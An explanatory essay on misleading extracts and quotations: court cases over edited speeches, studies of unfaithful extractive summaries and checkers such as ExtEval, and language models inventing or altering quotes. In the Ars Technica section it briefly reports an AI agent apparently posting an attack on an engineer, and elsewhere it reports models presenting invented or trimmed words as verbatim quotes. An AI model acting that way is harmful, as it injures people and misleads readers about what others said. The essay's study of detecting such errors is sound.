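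In July 2026 a judge ruled that the BBC could investigate how people had interpreted the speech but could not relitigate the riot, as Rutz and Bonavita reported in *Judge limits BBC from relitigating Jan. 6 in Trump lawsuit* (2026). On 10 November another judge, Jeffrey Kuntz, allowed the defamation claim to proceed without deciding its merits and dismissed the claim about trade practices, according to the Associated Press' *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed* (2026). A court has ordered Trump to give sworn testimony by 11 December. The trial is provisionally set to start on 15 February 2027, according to the Associated Press' *Trump's defamation lawsuit against the BBC is set to go to trial* (2026).

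### The spliced Obama clip

In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact examined a viral video in which Barack Obama appears to say that "ordinary men and women are too small-minded to govern their own affairs". He spoke those words in Brussels on 26 March 2014, but *Viral clip edited to misrepresent Obama's views on democratic ideals* (2026) rates the claim false because he was describing a view of power that he contrasted with democratic ideals.

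Snopes, another fact-checking site, transcribed a 19-second version of the clip. It opens with the end of a sentence from the first part of the speech, in which Obama said that this was a moment of testing for Europe, for the United States "and for the international order that we have worked for generations to build". Later in the speech, he warned that an older view of power had often threatened the ideals of self-government, and he introduced that view with the words "This alternative vision argues that". The clip jumps to the point immediately after those words, where Obama describes the claim about small-minded people and then the claim that order depends on individuals surrendering their rights to "an all-powerful sovereign". Because these claims now follow the phrase about the international order, they sound like Obama's own programme for the world.

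Jacobson's *Video of Barack Obama speech circulating on the Internet was edited* describes the claims about small-minded people and the sovereign as two separate thoughts that someone spliced together. The speech itself joins them in one sentence, and the edit misleads by cutting the five words before them.

No source shows that AI was used to make the clip. Full Fact concluded that someone had edited it, and the same splice was online by June 2014, when ordinary video software could produce it. The clip has kept circulating despite several corrections. Myth Detector's *Did Barack Obama Say That Ordinary People Are Incapable of Managing Their* addressed it in June 2025, more than a year before Full Fact did.

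### The rule applied to the plant passage

The late-starting clip, "We should close the plant tomorrow", makes the same cut as the Obama video. It distorts the speaker's meaning without changing a word, as the Court recognised can happen when it wrote that "an exact quotation out of context can distort meaning". The splice, "We should close the plant until the new line runs", distorts the speaker's meaning just as clearly.

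The quotation of the abandoned view is harder to judge. It probably fails, because it leaves readers unsure about something the mayor made clear, and that is a different effect on their minds. But two reasonable juries could disagree about it, as they might about "sex, women, fun".

The overstated summary has no quotation marks, so it would get some of the freedom the Court gives to interpretation. But that freedom is meant for ambiguous sources, and "until the new line runs" is not ambiguous, so dropping that condition is a material change.

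By contrast, "Until the new line is up, shutting the plant would black out the town" would pass under the rule even if printed as a direct quotation, though White would have objected to the quotation marks.

The mayor would probably lose a libel case over any of these. Wanting to close a power plant, or to keep it open, is an ordinary political position, and a false report of it is unlikely to expose anyone to hatred or contempt. Libel requires a false meaning that injures a reputation, but an extract can be unfaithful even if it flatters the speaker.

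### What carries over to software

A reader can compare the meaning of an extract with that of its source without knowing who made the extract or why. *Panorama*'s viewers would have got the same impression if a program had picked the passages by their similarity to a keyword and a language model had ordered them. This part of the Masson rule can therefore apply to software without change.

The Court's tolerance for altered wording carries over less well to software that makes clips. That tolerance rests largely on the difficulties of reporters who work from notes, whereas the software has the recording. White's reply to the majority is much stronger when applied to software. A program can easily copy the words from a checked transcript, or drop the quotation marks when it rewords them. A sensible standard for software would require exact words inside quotation marks, apart from marked omissions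 and the removal of hesitations, and also apply the test of meaning. Language models that supply a speaker's words from memory can get the wording wrong even when they preserve the meaning.

Fault, by contrast, matters for liability. A public figure who sues for libel in the United States must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The BBC argues that the people responsible for the programme must have had this state of mind, and the judge accepted that principle. As Trump stresses, somebody at *Panorama* chose to join two passages from opposite ends of a speech, but that person may have sincerely believed that the result was a fair summary. Software has no such beliefs to examine, and an automated pipeline may produce a clip without anyone having listened to the recording.

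A court would then have to look at the people who built the tool or published its output. In Masson's case, the evidence that Malcolm might have been reckless included that she had the tapes and no tight deadline. The operator of a clipping service is in much the same position, but neither case settles whether ignoring a tool's known errors would be reckless. Faithfulness can be tested without answering that question. The second Masson jury cleared Malcolm but found some of her quotations false, and a faithfulness test should count those quotations as failures.

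The burden of proof doesn't transfer to a program that checks clips before publication either. Masson had to prove his case by "clear and convincing" evidence, a high standard meant to protect the press from ruinous lawsuits. A false alarm from the program takes an editor a few minutes to review, so it makes sense to flag doubtful cases.

Unlike viewers of a finished programme, software can log the position of every join. However, the length of a gap is a poor guide to how much it distorts the speech. *Panorama* skipped more than 54 minutes, while the splice in the plant passage reverses the mayor's position by removing eight words, or less than three seconds of talk. Reading what surrounds each cut would be more useful. The words "This alternative vision argues that" come immediately before the passage in the Obama clip, and Trump's "peacefully and patriotically" came within a minute of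 the first passage that *Panorama* used. A checker that read one minute of transcript on either side of every join would have found both.

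## Exact sentences that still mislead: a study of 1,600 extracted summaries

*Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) lists five problems that a program should look for when it reads the transcript on either side of a cut. The list is based on machine summaries made entirely of copied text, 30.3% of which had at least one of the problems. The problems also apply to podcasts and interviews, but the rates don't, because the study covered written news and systems that predate today's large language models.

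The result went against the common assumption that extractive summaries are faithful because copied sentences contain nothing invented. Researchers often recommend extraction for this reason, and even after this study, *Extractive Summarization via ChatGPT for Faithful Summary Generation* (2023) described extractive summaries as "faithful to the original text".

Zhang and colleagues picked 100 articles at random from a standard collection of CNN and *Daily Mail* stories, and gathered summaries of each from 16 extractive systems. Nearly all the systems copy whole sentences, but one copies smaller pieces, usually clauses, which linguists call elementary discourse units.

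Four people with training in language research spent about three months labelling the 1,600 summaries. Two of them read each summary independently, with the copied text underlined in the article. For four of the five problems, the pair then discussed their differences until they agreed, so the published labels don't show how often they disagreed at first. The fifth problem, a catch-all for other misleading information, is more a matter of opinion, so each reader saw the other's reasons but could keep their own verdict. At least one reader flagged 149 summaries (9.3%) for this problem, and both flagged 79 (4.9%). The study counts only the 79.

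### The five problems

Most of the examples come from one article about Mount Everest. It opens with the fact that most climbers who try for the summit fail, then continues, "But they do leave their trash. Thousands of pounds of it." The next sentence begins "That's why" and describes an Indian army team's plan to bring waste down from the high camps.

**Incorrect coreference (3.9% of summaries).** Coreference is the link between a word such as "it" or "that" and what the word stands for. One system copied the sentence about failed climbs and the "That's why" sentence but left out the part about trash. "That" now seems to refer to the failed climbs, as if the army were going up because so few people reach the top.

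**Incomplete coreference (15.4%).** A word such as "that" or "its" has nothing to refer to in the summary, or could refer to several things. One summary starts with "That's why" but leaves out the reason. In another, about a record penalty for the Californian utility PG&E, "its website" could mean the website of the company or of the commission that ordered the penalty.

**Incorrect discourse (1.1%).** A linking word or fragment is joined to the wrong text. The system that copies clauses put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash". According to the article, they died trying to climb the mountain.

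**Incomplete discourse (10.7%).** The summary omits the statement that a linking word or fragment depends on. A third Everest summary opens with "But they do leave their trash", and readers never learn what the "But" contrasts with.

**Other misleading information (4.9%).** In the example, a 124-pound woman easily won a steak-eating contest against teams that included football players and wrestlers. The summary kept the sentence introducing the "hulking football players and pro wrestlers", the one saying the contest "wasn't even close", and "That's more than 13 pounds of steak". It left out the woman, so the football players and wrestlers appear to have won.

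These types can overlap. In the article, "That's" refers to the steaks the woman ate, so the last example could also count as incorrect coreference. The annotators were supposed to use the fifth label only where none of the others fitted. The total of 30.3% is therefore more reliable than the breakdown by type.

The total also mixes serious faults with mild ones. Only incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse make a summary false by the study's definitions, and together they affect at most 5.1% of the summaries. Zhang and colleagues treat summaries with only the other faults as supported by the article but open to misreading. They cite an earlier finding that about 30% of abstractive summaries of articles from the same collection were unsupported by their source, so copying is still much safer than rewording by this strict standard.

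However, some supposedly milder cases are worse than their label suggests. One article recalls early news reports that the Busby girls, born in Houston, were the first all-female quintuplets born in the United States, then corrects those reports by citing a set born in San Antonio in 1959. The clause-copying system produced "the Busby girls were the first all-female quintuplets". Zhang and colleagues classify this as incomplete discourse and comment on the missing "born in the U.S." But the system also dropped the words "Early news reports said", so a claim that the article corrects reads as fact. The late-starting clip of the mayor has the same fault.

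### Which systems did worst

The two worst systems were "oracles", which use the human-written reference summary to pick the passages with the highest ROUGE score (word overlap) against it. Nobody could deploy such a system, but it shows the best score that extraction can reach. The oracle that copies clauses had 104 problems per 100 summaries, counting each type at most once per summary, and the one that copies sentences had 63. The best system, which just takes the first three sentences of the article, had five.

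Pursuing ROUGE doesn't explain the unfaithful extracts well. Among the systems other than the oracles, the one with the lowest ROUGE score had 58 problems per 100 summaries, nearly as many as the sentence oracle, while the one with the highest had 22. A better explanation is which part of the story the text comes from. The opening of a news story makes sense without anything before it. The sentence oracle often takes sentences from the middle, where "he", "but" and "that's why" depend on earlier text. Joining loose clauses also adds false connections.

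### ExtEval

Zhang and colleagues built an automatic measure, ExtEval, to find these problems. It uses a coreference model, which is software that groups the words in a text that refer to the same thing. ExtEval runs this model on the article and on the summary, then makes four checks.

1. If a word such as "that" belongs to one group in the article and to a different group in the summary, the summary gets one point for incorrect coreference.
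2. If a group in the summary starts with a pronoun or a phrase such as "the team", and the article had introduced the same thing earlier, the summary gets one point for incomplete coreference.
3. If the summary contains a linking word such as "but", "so" or "however" without the neighbouring sentence that the word needs, it gets one point. The same applies to a clause copied without the clause before it. This check covers both discourse problems and can't tell them apart.
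4. A sentiment model rates how positive each sentence is. ExtEval averages the ratings for the summary and for the article, and adds the difference between them, which is a number from 0 to 1.

The score is the sum of the checks' results. For the summary that opens with "But they do leave their trash", the second check should flag "they" and the third should flag "But", adding 1 each. If the average sentiment were 0.3 in the summary and 0.5 in the article, the difference would add 0.2, for a total of 2.2.

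The table gives each measure's correlation with the human labels, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| Measure | All five problems | Other misleading information |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2, overlap of word pairs | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| DAE, an entailment checker | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| FactCC, an entailment checker | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| QuestEval, which compares answers to questions | 0.17 | 0.08 |
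| BERTScore, which compares word meanings | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| ExtEval | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| ExtEval's sentiment check alone | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The entailment checkers do badly because they check a summary one sentence or one phrase at a time, and a copied sentence always matches the source. FactCC's training data labels every source sentence as faithful, and FactCC scored the sentence oracle 0.95 out of 1.

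Some later work still relies on checks of this kind. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) reports that extractive summaries were the most faithful on average, according to a newer automatic checker. That result may reflect little more than the similarity between copied text and its source. Other evaluators have started to treat lost context as a separate fault. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) has a category for summary sentences that leave out crucial context and so significantly change the source's intended meaning.

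ExtEval's lead over the older measures is less secure than it appears in the table. Its lists of pronouns and linking words contain terms that were frequent in the same 1,600 summaries used to test it. On a separate collection, with four extractive systems, its correlation with expert ratings fell to 0.10, slightly below BERTScore's 0.13, though its rank correlation was slightly higher, 0.16 to 0.14. ExtEval also missed more than half of the 60 incorrect coreferences that annotators found, although 28 of the 32 it flagged were real.

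None of the measures can detect selective emphasis, as in the steak contest, because the fault lies in what the extract omits. The other four problems usually leave a visible trace in the extract, such as a stray "but" or an "it" with nothing before it. To find selective emphasis, software would have to work out which omitted fact matters most and what readers will believe without it. Sentiment is a poor substitute for that, since a story about an eating contest is cheerful whoever wins. The annotators themselves agreed on only 79 of 149 cases, so no checker could match their labels very closely.

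### From articles to recordings

The plant passage can show all five problems if we add one sentence to the interview. Suppose the mayor had also said earlier, "Some people want to sell the library."

| Problem | Extract | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | "Some people want to sell the library. I used to think so too." | The mayor seems to have favoured selling the library |
| Incomplete coreference | "I used to think so too." | Nobody can tell what the mayor used to think |
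| Incorrect discourse | "We should close the plant until the new line runs." | The condition attaches to the wrong statement |
| Incomplete discourse | "We should close the plant tomorrow." | Other people's view sounds like the mayor's |
| Other misleading information | "People keep telling me we should close the plant tomorrow. I used to think so too." | The mayor's present view is missing |

The two incorrect extracts are splices and the other three are continuous. A continuous clip keeps each sentence next to its original neighbours, so it misleads mainly by starting after the words that explain it or stopping before a qualification. A splice carries both risks at every join, and it can also create links that the speaker never made. A title can create such links even in a continuous clip. If "I used to think so too" appears under the title "Mayor on selling the library", viewers will connect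 the two.

Of the systems in the study, the one that takes an article's first three sentences is most like a continuous clip, but its low error rate makes clips look more reliable than they are. Its summary starts where the article starts, so only its end can be in the wrong place. A clip from the middle of an interview can also start in the wrong place, for example with the answer to a question that the clip leaves out.

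ExtEval would probably give the last extract in the table a score close to zero, because every reference in it is intact and every linking word still has the text it connects to. The sign of trouble is outside the extract, in the "But" that opens the next sentence. ExtEval looks for words inside the extract that depend on something outside it. At the end of a clip, it is more useful to check the next few sentences of the transcript for a "but", "however" or "actually" that takes back what the clip presented.

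In a small check on medical papers, Zhang and colleagues found five incomplete coreferences, two incorrect ones and one discourse problem of each kind in 23 oracle summaries. Summaries of conversation probably have more of these problems, since people talking to each other can leave a great deal unsaid.

Newer software for selecting text still separates statements from what they depend on. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant but Incomplete*, tested six programs that shorten long documents before a language model reads them. The programs score pieces of text for importance and keep the highest-scoring ones. In one example, a program kept a sentence about the music executive Tim DuBois and another placing Southwest City in McDonald County, but deleted the fact that DuBois was born in Southwest City. When the programs kept 30% of the text, they broke such links in 32% to 60% of 184 test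 cases, all of them written text. Links were broken by all six programs in only 5% of the cases and by at least one program in 95%, so the problem comes more from choosing each piece separately than from a few difficult passages.

### Rewriting a sentence so that it stands alone

One repair is to use the context to rewrite the extract so that readers can understand it on its own. Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) defined this task for software in *Decontextualization*, requiring the new sentence to be true under the same conditions as the original. On a Wikipedia page about Croatia at the football World Cup, for example, "Their best result thus far" becomes "The Croatia national football team's best result thus far in the FIFA World Cup".

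The definition deliberately leaves out implicature, which is what a speaker suggests without stating it. If someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup and hears that its best result was reaching the final, the reply implies "no", but the rewritten sentence doesn't have to. This exclusion matters a lot in the mayor's case. "I used to think so too" could become "The mayor used to think that we should close the plant tomorrow", which satisfies the definition but only hints that the mayor has changed position and doesn't give the new one.

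Choi and colleagues collected human rewrites of Wikipedia sentences, 11,290 of them for training. Annotators judged that 31% of the training sentences already stood alone, 60% needed editing and 9% could not be fixed by editing, often because they belonged to a story or depended heavily on the sentences before them. The permitted edits included replacing pronouns, completing names, adding a short phrase and deleting linking words such as "therefore". Deleting linking words from a political interview could do harm. Without its "But", the mayor's last sentence reads more smoothly but loses the only sign that it was a reply to something.

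Two of the researchers compared 100 rewrites by their largest model with human ones, and judged 67.5% of the model's rewrites to be sufficiently and correctly decontextualized, compared with 78.5% of the human ones. The model relied heavily on the page title and sometimes failed to identify people or things other than the page's main subject. It rarely invented facts. In a pilot study, news and fiction were substantially harder to decontextualize than encyclopedia text, which is partly why the project used Wikipedia. Transcripts of conversation are likely to be harder still, and a podcast title often identifies only the guest.

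Deng, Chen and Vlachos (2025), in *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning*, scored rewrites by how closely their additions and deletions matched those of human editors. GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, scored 0.37 with a plain instruction, below the 2021 model's 0.52. Its score rose to 0.50 when it split the text into clauses, identified the unclear ones and found the context that explained them before rewriting the sentence. GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones may well do better.

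One of the paper's own showcase examples contains a serious mistake. The source passage is about Ashley Abbott, a soap opera character first played by Eileen Davidson. Davidson left in 1988, and two other actresses played the role until she returned in 1999. The rewritten sentence describes Davidson as the most notable performer of the role "until Davidson's return in 1999", which makes no sense. The added phrase, which Deng and colleagues present as an enrichment, is an incorrect discourse link because its "until" is attached to the wrong statement, as in the splice of the mayor's remarks.

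Software can also add too much detail. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) argue that a rewrite should add as little as possible beyond what readers need to identify the subject, because each extra detail could be wrong. They rewrote claims from chatbot answers and checked them against articles written to lack one of the extra details. With a simple rewriting instruction, 13.4% of all claims changed from supported to unsupported in the automatic check. A more restrictive instruction reduced this to 3.9%. Human reviewers blamed excess detail for 72.5% of these changes under the simple instruction and 43.8% under the restrictive one.

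Sometimes the added context comes from outside the source. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) describes a review of 80 cases in which a language model had to add all the context a claim needed. The reviewers accepted 76. In three of the other four, the model had added outside knowledge, such as the fact that conventional fossil fuel vehicles have internal combustion engines. If such an addition appeared in a quotation, readers would attribute it to the speaker.

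### Restoring context to recorded speech

A writer can replace "it" with "the plant" in a text, but in a recording the mayor still says "it". To change that, software would have to fabricate speech by synthesizing the mayor's voice, or hide a splice by copying "the plant" from elsewhere in the interview. Any honest repair therefore keeps the recorded words and adds context through a bracketed insertion in the written version, a longer clip, or a caption.

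**Bracketed insertions** suit printed quotations and subtitles, as in "Until the new line runs, closing it [the plant] would leave the town without power." In *A Question Answering Framework for Decontextualizing User-facing Snippets from Scientific Documents*, Newman, Soldaini and colleagues (2023) argue that readers must be able to see which words the software added, and they adopt the square brackets writers already use for this. Their system generates questions about an excerpt, finds the answers in the source paper and inserts them.

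In a small human evaluation, evaluators found only 38% of the system's rewrites convincing, though they accepted only 42% of the human ones. The system left out relevant information or raised new questions in 45% of cases, and it failed to bracket its edits properly in 24%. Newer models should make fewer of these mistakes, and for speech the bracket errors are easy to catch. A program can delete everything in brackets, compare the remaining words with the transcript, and reject the quotation if they differ anywhere that an omission isn't marked.

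Bracketed insertions work well for supplying a missing name or clarifying a pronoun, but badly for supplying a missing argument. They also don't help someone who only listens to a podcast clip and never sees the text.

**Wider cuts** restore context without adding new words. At the pace of the news videos described earlier, restoring "People keep telling me" to the late-starting clip adds just over a second. Restoring context doesn't have to make the extract longer. When Hu and colleagues put back a missing paragraph and removed at least the same amount of less useful text, a language model's accuracy on the affected questions rose by 29 to 34 percentage points.

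That experiment relied on people to label which paragraph was missing. An automatic version, which trained a classifier to choose sentences to restore, gained only 4.7 points on one set of questions. Adding random sentences gained 2.0 points, and the difference could be chance. An older approach, which Hu and colleagues trace to a 2016 summarizer, selects a sentence only if it also includes the text its pronouns depend on. A clipping program could adopt that rule, but it would not help with missing conditions or reported views.

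The other limit is that the missing context can be too far away to include. In the long documents that Hu and colleagues examined, when a summary kept a later reference to a person or thing but left out the first mention, the two were an average of 89 sentences apart in the original. At 15 words a sentence, that would be about seven minutes of talk, which is far too much to add to a clip.

**Context captions** can supply context from distant parts of a recording. *Bridging Context Gaps* (Mohanty, Xuan and colleagues, 2024) tested them on recorded community discussions that lasted about an hour. Language models used the transcripts to write an introduction to each of 90 excerpts that people had highlighted. GPT-4o's introductions raised readers' ratings of how understandable the excerpts were from 3.43 to about 4.1 out of 5.

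Their agreement with the speaker also rose, from 3.57 to about 4.0, and so did their trust in the speaker. People may have understood the speaker better, or the introductions may have been flattering. The study had no group that read the whole conversation, so we can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right.

The introductions were weakest on some of the context that clips most often lack. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with human notes, GPT-4o scored 0.87 to 0.93 for the speaker's name but only 0.52 to 0.74 for the question or comment that prompted the speaker. The 0.52 came from the instruction that specifically asked for social details such as the speaker's background. For interview clips, the instruction should ask for the interviewer's question first, or the software could copy it from the transcript.

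Mohanty and colleagues also asked the models to explain unfamiliar terms from outside knowledge, and readers found correct explanations helpful. Ramnath and colleagues would count the same explanations as errors, because their scheme for judging summaries penalizes any definition, motive or correction that is not in the conversation. The two positions are compatible if the caption keeps the speaker's claims separate from the editor's notes. For example, an editor may explain what the new power line is, as long as viewers don't think the mayor gave the explanation.

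A caption for a short clip of the mayor might read, "Asked about closing the plant, the mayor argues for keeping it open until a new power line is running." Like a title, the caption needs its own check against the transcript. It can also be lost when someone reposts the video, whereas the extra seconds of a longer cut stay in the clip.

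## Asking a language model for a speaker's exact words

Brackets, longer cuts and captions can restore context only if the quoted words are the speaker's own. When an editor gives a chatbot a transcript and asks for the best quotes, the chatbot may return words the speaker didn't say.

A language model asked for a speaker's exact words generates them one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, rather than copying the passage from the transcript. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the transcript, the request and the text so far, and the software picks one of the more likely ones. When the transcript is in the prompt, the speaker's actual next word is usually the most likely, so models can reproduce text very well. But where the speaker rambled or stumbled, the next word of a tidier sentence may be nearly as likely, and the software may pick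 it instead.

Even a low error rate adds up over a long quotation. If a model had a 99% chance of getting each word right, it would reproduce the mayor's thirty words exactly in only 74% of attempts. One error can also lead to others, because a model that writes "shutting" for "closing" then continues from its own version of the sentence.

Software can enforce exact copying by numbering the sentences in the transcript, asking the model for sentence numbers instead of words, and copying the chosen sentences itself. The model may still choose a bad passage, but it can't reword the passage. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems including LongCite, which has models point to sentences in roughly this way.

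The risk of misquotation is much greater when the model doesn't have the source. In *GRACE*, Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer legal questions with quotations from Canadian statutes. When the prompt included the statute, 19.5% of the model's quotations could not be traced to the text, compared with 83.2% when it didn't. The answers written without the statute still read fluently.

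### Invented quotes in an article and a book

On 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published an article about an AI agent that had apparently posted an attack on an engineer, Scott Shambaugh. Shambaugh objected that he had never said the words the article attributed to him. The site withdrew the article, and two days after publication its editor acknowledged "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool" in an *Editor’s Note* (2026). Futurism's *Drawing Lines* reports that the site later dismissed the reporter, Benj Edwards.

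Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* reports Edwards's statement that he had been working with a fever and had tried to use an experimental tool, based on Anthropic's Claude Code, to "extract relevant verbatim source material". Verbatim copying is the easiest kind of output to check. Whichever program produced the false quotes, searching for each one in Shambaugh's own writing would have exposed them.

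*The Future of Truth*, a book about AI by the media entrepreneur Steven Rosenbaum, came out in May 2026 with similar errors. The *New York Times* found more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotes in the sections it reviewed, in a report reprinted by the *Miami Herald* as *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*. One quoted the technology journalist Kara Swisher comparing an AI model to a mirror. Swisher replied that she "never said that", according to FlowingData's *Book about future of truth contains generated quotes* (2026). Rosenbaum (2026) later said in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* that 26 quotes didn't hold up. They had stayed in the book through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes.

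Rosenbaum said he had used ChatGPT and Claude "during the research, writing and editing process", according to Northeastern University's *Book publishing’s AI panic is here and nobody knows what to do*. That is a much broader task than extracting quotes from a given text, and it leaves more room for a chatbot to produce a plausible but invented quote. Editors are unlikely to notice such a quote because it fits the argument and reads well.

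In *Steven Rosenbaum*, the notes to a podcast interview, Harbinger (2026) recommends opening every link a chatbot supplies and confirming that the exact words appear on the page. This would have caught the invented quotes. The check also has to confirm who said the words, because a misattributed quote can be someone else's real words.

### Searching the transcript for a quote

A program can easily check a quotation against a transcript by searching for it as one unbroken string of characters. An exact search fails on trivial differences, such as a curly apostrophe or a capital letter at the start, so the program first normalizes both texts. Zhang and colleagues, who worked with written clinical guidelines, put everything in lower case, make quotation marks and dashes uniform, and replace each run of spaces with a single space.

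For speech, it also makes sense to ignore most punctuation, because the transcription software had to guess it. Question marks are an exception because they can change the meaning. "We should close the plant?" could be the mayor repeating an interviewer's suggestion in disbelief.

A simple search also rejects quotations with honest omissions, so Zhang and colleagues split a quotation at each ellipsis and require the pieces to appear in the source in the same order. Their rule ignores any piece shorter than ten characters, as long as two longer ones remain, so an invented "not yet" between two ellipses would pass. For speech, a program should check the short pieces too.

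The model that wrote the answers in Xu and colleagues' dataset was told to quote character for character, but it often joined separate excerpts without an ellipsis. Typically it attached the opening words of a legal provision to the one subparagraph that applied. This is legitimate in a statute, where the opening words govern every subparagraph, but a simple search for the joined text would find no match, making the quotation look invented.

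Xu and colleagues therefore sort quotations into six grades:

- "exact", for identical text
- "normalised", which ignores differences in spacing and in emphasis such as bold type
- "cleaned", which also ignores details such as quotation marks and section notes
- "assembled", for separate pieces that all appear in the source
- "partial", if at least half of the pieces appear
- "unsupported", for everything else

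They discarded examples with quotations in the last two grades.

An assembled quotation deserves much more suspicion in conversation, because one sentence doesn't normally govern another several sentences later. The table shows how such a search would treat five versions of the mayor's remarks.

| Printed as the mayor's words | Result of the search |
|---|---|
| "People keep telling me we should close the plant tomorrow. I used to think so too." | Exact match |
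| "We should close the plant tomorrow." | Match, ignoring the capital |
| "We should close the plant … until the new line runs." | Match in pieces, with the omission marked |
| "We should close the plant until the new line runs." | Match in pieces, with no omission marked |
| "Until the new line is up, shutting the plant would black out the town." | No match |

The search rightly rejects the last version as a quotation, but that is the only one of the five that conveys the mayor's position.

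Even for wording, a match with a transcript proves less than a match with a printed source, because the transcript may contain a misheard word. Someone still has to check important quotations against the audio. If the program searches the whole transcript instead of only the mayor's turns, it will also accept the interviewer's words as the mayor's.

### Quotes from parent-teacher interviews

In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, Chen and Ou (2026) measured how often quotes from a conversation match the transcript. Their software drafts education plans for children with special needs. For each concern a parent raises, the model has to supply a quote. A program then normalizes the characters, removes all spaces, and searches the transcript for the quote. Removing spaces is harmless in Chinese, which doesn't put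 spaces between words, but in English it would make "now here" match "nowhere".

| Model | Quotes found verbatim | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38 of 40 | 95.0% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 34 of 36 | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 of 32 | 46.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 13 of 32 | 40.6% |
| Breeze-7B, a small model that runs offline | 7 of 28 | 25.0% |
| Breeze-7B, trained on this task | 17 of 21 | 81.0% |

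Some quotes differed from the transcript only in punctuation. Ignoring punctuation raised the match rate to 59.4% (19 of 32 quotes) for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash-Preview. The remaining 13 quotes from each model had other differences.

All the models received the same instruction, which asked for concerns drawn from the parent's own words but didn't say that the quote had to be an exact copy. A light paraphrase is a reasonable response to that request, so the low scores may reflect how the models interpreted it more than how well they can copy. GPT-5.4 was also included in the clinical test by Zhang and colleagues, where the instructions required verbatim quotes, and 97.4% of its quotes passed. That test used written English and a more forgiving search, which probably explains part of the difference. Still, it makes sense to ask explicitly for exact quotes when they are needed.

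The test set was only ten synthetic interviews, which GPT-5.4 wrote and two teachers rated for how much they sounded like real recordings. Real parents interrupt themselves and lose track of what they were saying, which gives a model more to tidy up. With 32 quotes, the margin of error is at least 17 percentage points either way. That is too wide to rank GPT-5.4 against Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, but both trail DeepSeek-V3.2 by more than chance is likely to explain.

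Chen and Ou also tried forcing the output into a fixed format by blocking any token that would break it. Developers often do this so that other software can read the result. The untrained Breeze-7B model filled in the format correctly for all ten interviews, but three-quarters of its quotes were not in the transcript. Training the model on 582 examples to quote exactly made far more difference. The trained model scored 87.5% without the forced format, slightly higher than with it.

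### The dispute over interview quotes in research

Researchers who study interviews often sort passages into themes and quote participants to illustrate each theme. *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence* (Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Microsoft's Copilot chatbot could do this with published interview data. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (De Paoli, 2025) disputes that paper's conclusions and reproduces its counts for one dataset, from a study of parents with traits of borderline personality disorder and practitioners who work with such parents.

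The original researchers had published 60 quotes from that dataset, 57 verbatim and three modified. Copilot supplied eight, one modified and seven fabricated. The exact counts are somewhat uncertain because *Correction* (Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues, 2025) replaced an incorrect supplementary table of quotes and an incorrect figure on their accuracy.

De Paoli blames the design of the test. Copilot received all the interviews at once and was asked for a complete analysis in 800 words, covering four to eight themes, the number of participants behind each, and supporting quotes. The request didn't say the quotes had to be exact.

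For his reply, De Paoli gave GPT-4o one interview at a time and asked for codes (short labels for ideas in the text), each with a quote. This produced 273 quotes. He checked a sample of 21 and traced all of them to the interviews, though the model had shortened four.

De Paoli's result shows that a language model can supply real interview quotes, and that the Copilot result doesn't apply to every model and method. De Paoli used a different model, shorter inputs and a simpler task, so the result doesn't show which of these helped. The sample of 21 quotes is also small, though a string search could have checked all 273 in seconds. If 13% of the quotes were invented, a random sample of that size would still contain no invented ones about one time in twenty.

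The shortened quotes are a problem too. In the one De Paoli prints, a practitioner complains that there is "never any childcare or school holidays or whatever", then calls this a basic that services need to be able to provide. GPT-4o's version ends "there's never any childcare we need to be able to provide", which literally means that nobody has to provide childcare. De Paoli compares the cut to how researchers tighten quotes when they write up interviews, and he notes that the published paper also trimmed this passage. But the model didn't mark the omission, and its splice created a link the speaker never made. This arguably changed the meaning, which would be the test under the Masson rule.

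De Paoli counts such quotes as present in the data, but a stricter count would classify them as "modified". That would make 19% of his sample modified, compared with 5% of the quotes that the original researchers published. The comparison is rough, and the model was sometimes more literal than the researchers. In one quote it kept an "ehm" that the researchers had removed. But it also started that quote later and left out the words "I feel on one hand", which mark the statement as an opinion and as one side of a contrast.

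### Exact quotes that don't support the claim

Language models also use quotations as evidence for their own statements, but even an exact quotation can fail to fully support the statement. Zhang and colleagues had 14 models answer 222 questions using guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, following each claim with words copied from the guidelines. A program checked the wording, and then an LLM judge decided whether the quotes supported every point in the claim. The judge agreed well with two human annotators on a sample of 70 cases.

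Claude Opus 5 provided exact quotes for 98.0% of its claims, but those quotes fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. Its average support rate over three runs was 41.2%. GPT-5.4 provided exact quotes for 98.3% of its claims, so a check of wording alone would have rated the two models about equally. However, GPT-5.4's quotes fully supported 75.6% of its claims, about twice the rate for Claude Opus 5.

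When Claude's quotes didn't fully support a claim, they nearly always supported part of it. In one answer, it wrote that a patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quote covered the dose and the purpose but not the 12 weeks. Claude's main fault was quoting too little text, since the missing evidence was usually in the guideline sections it had read. When a second model searched those sections, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%.

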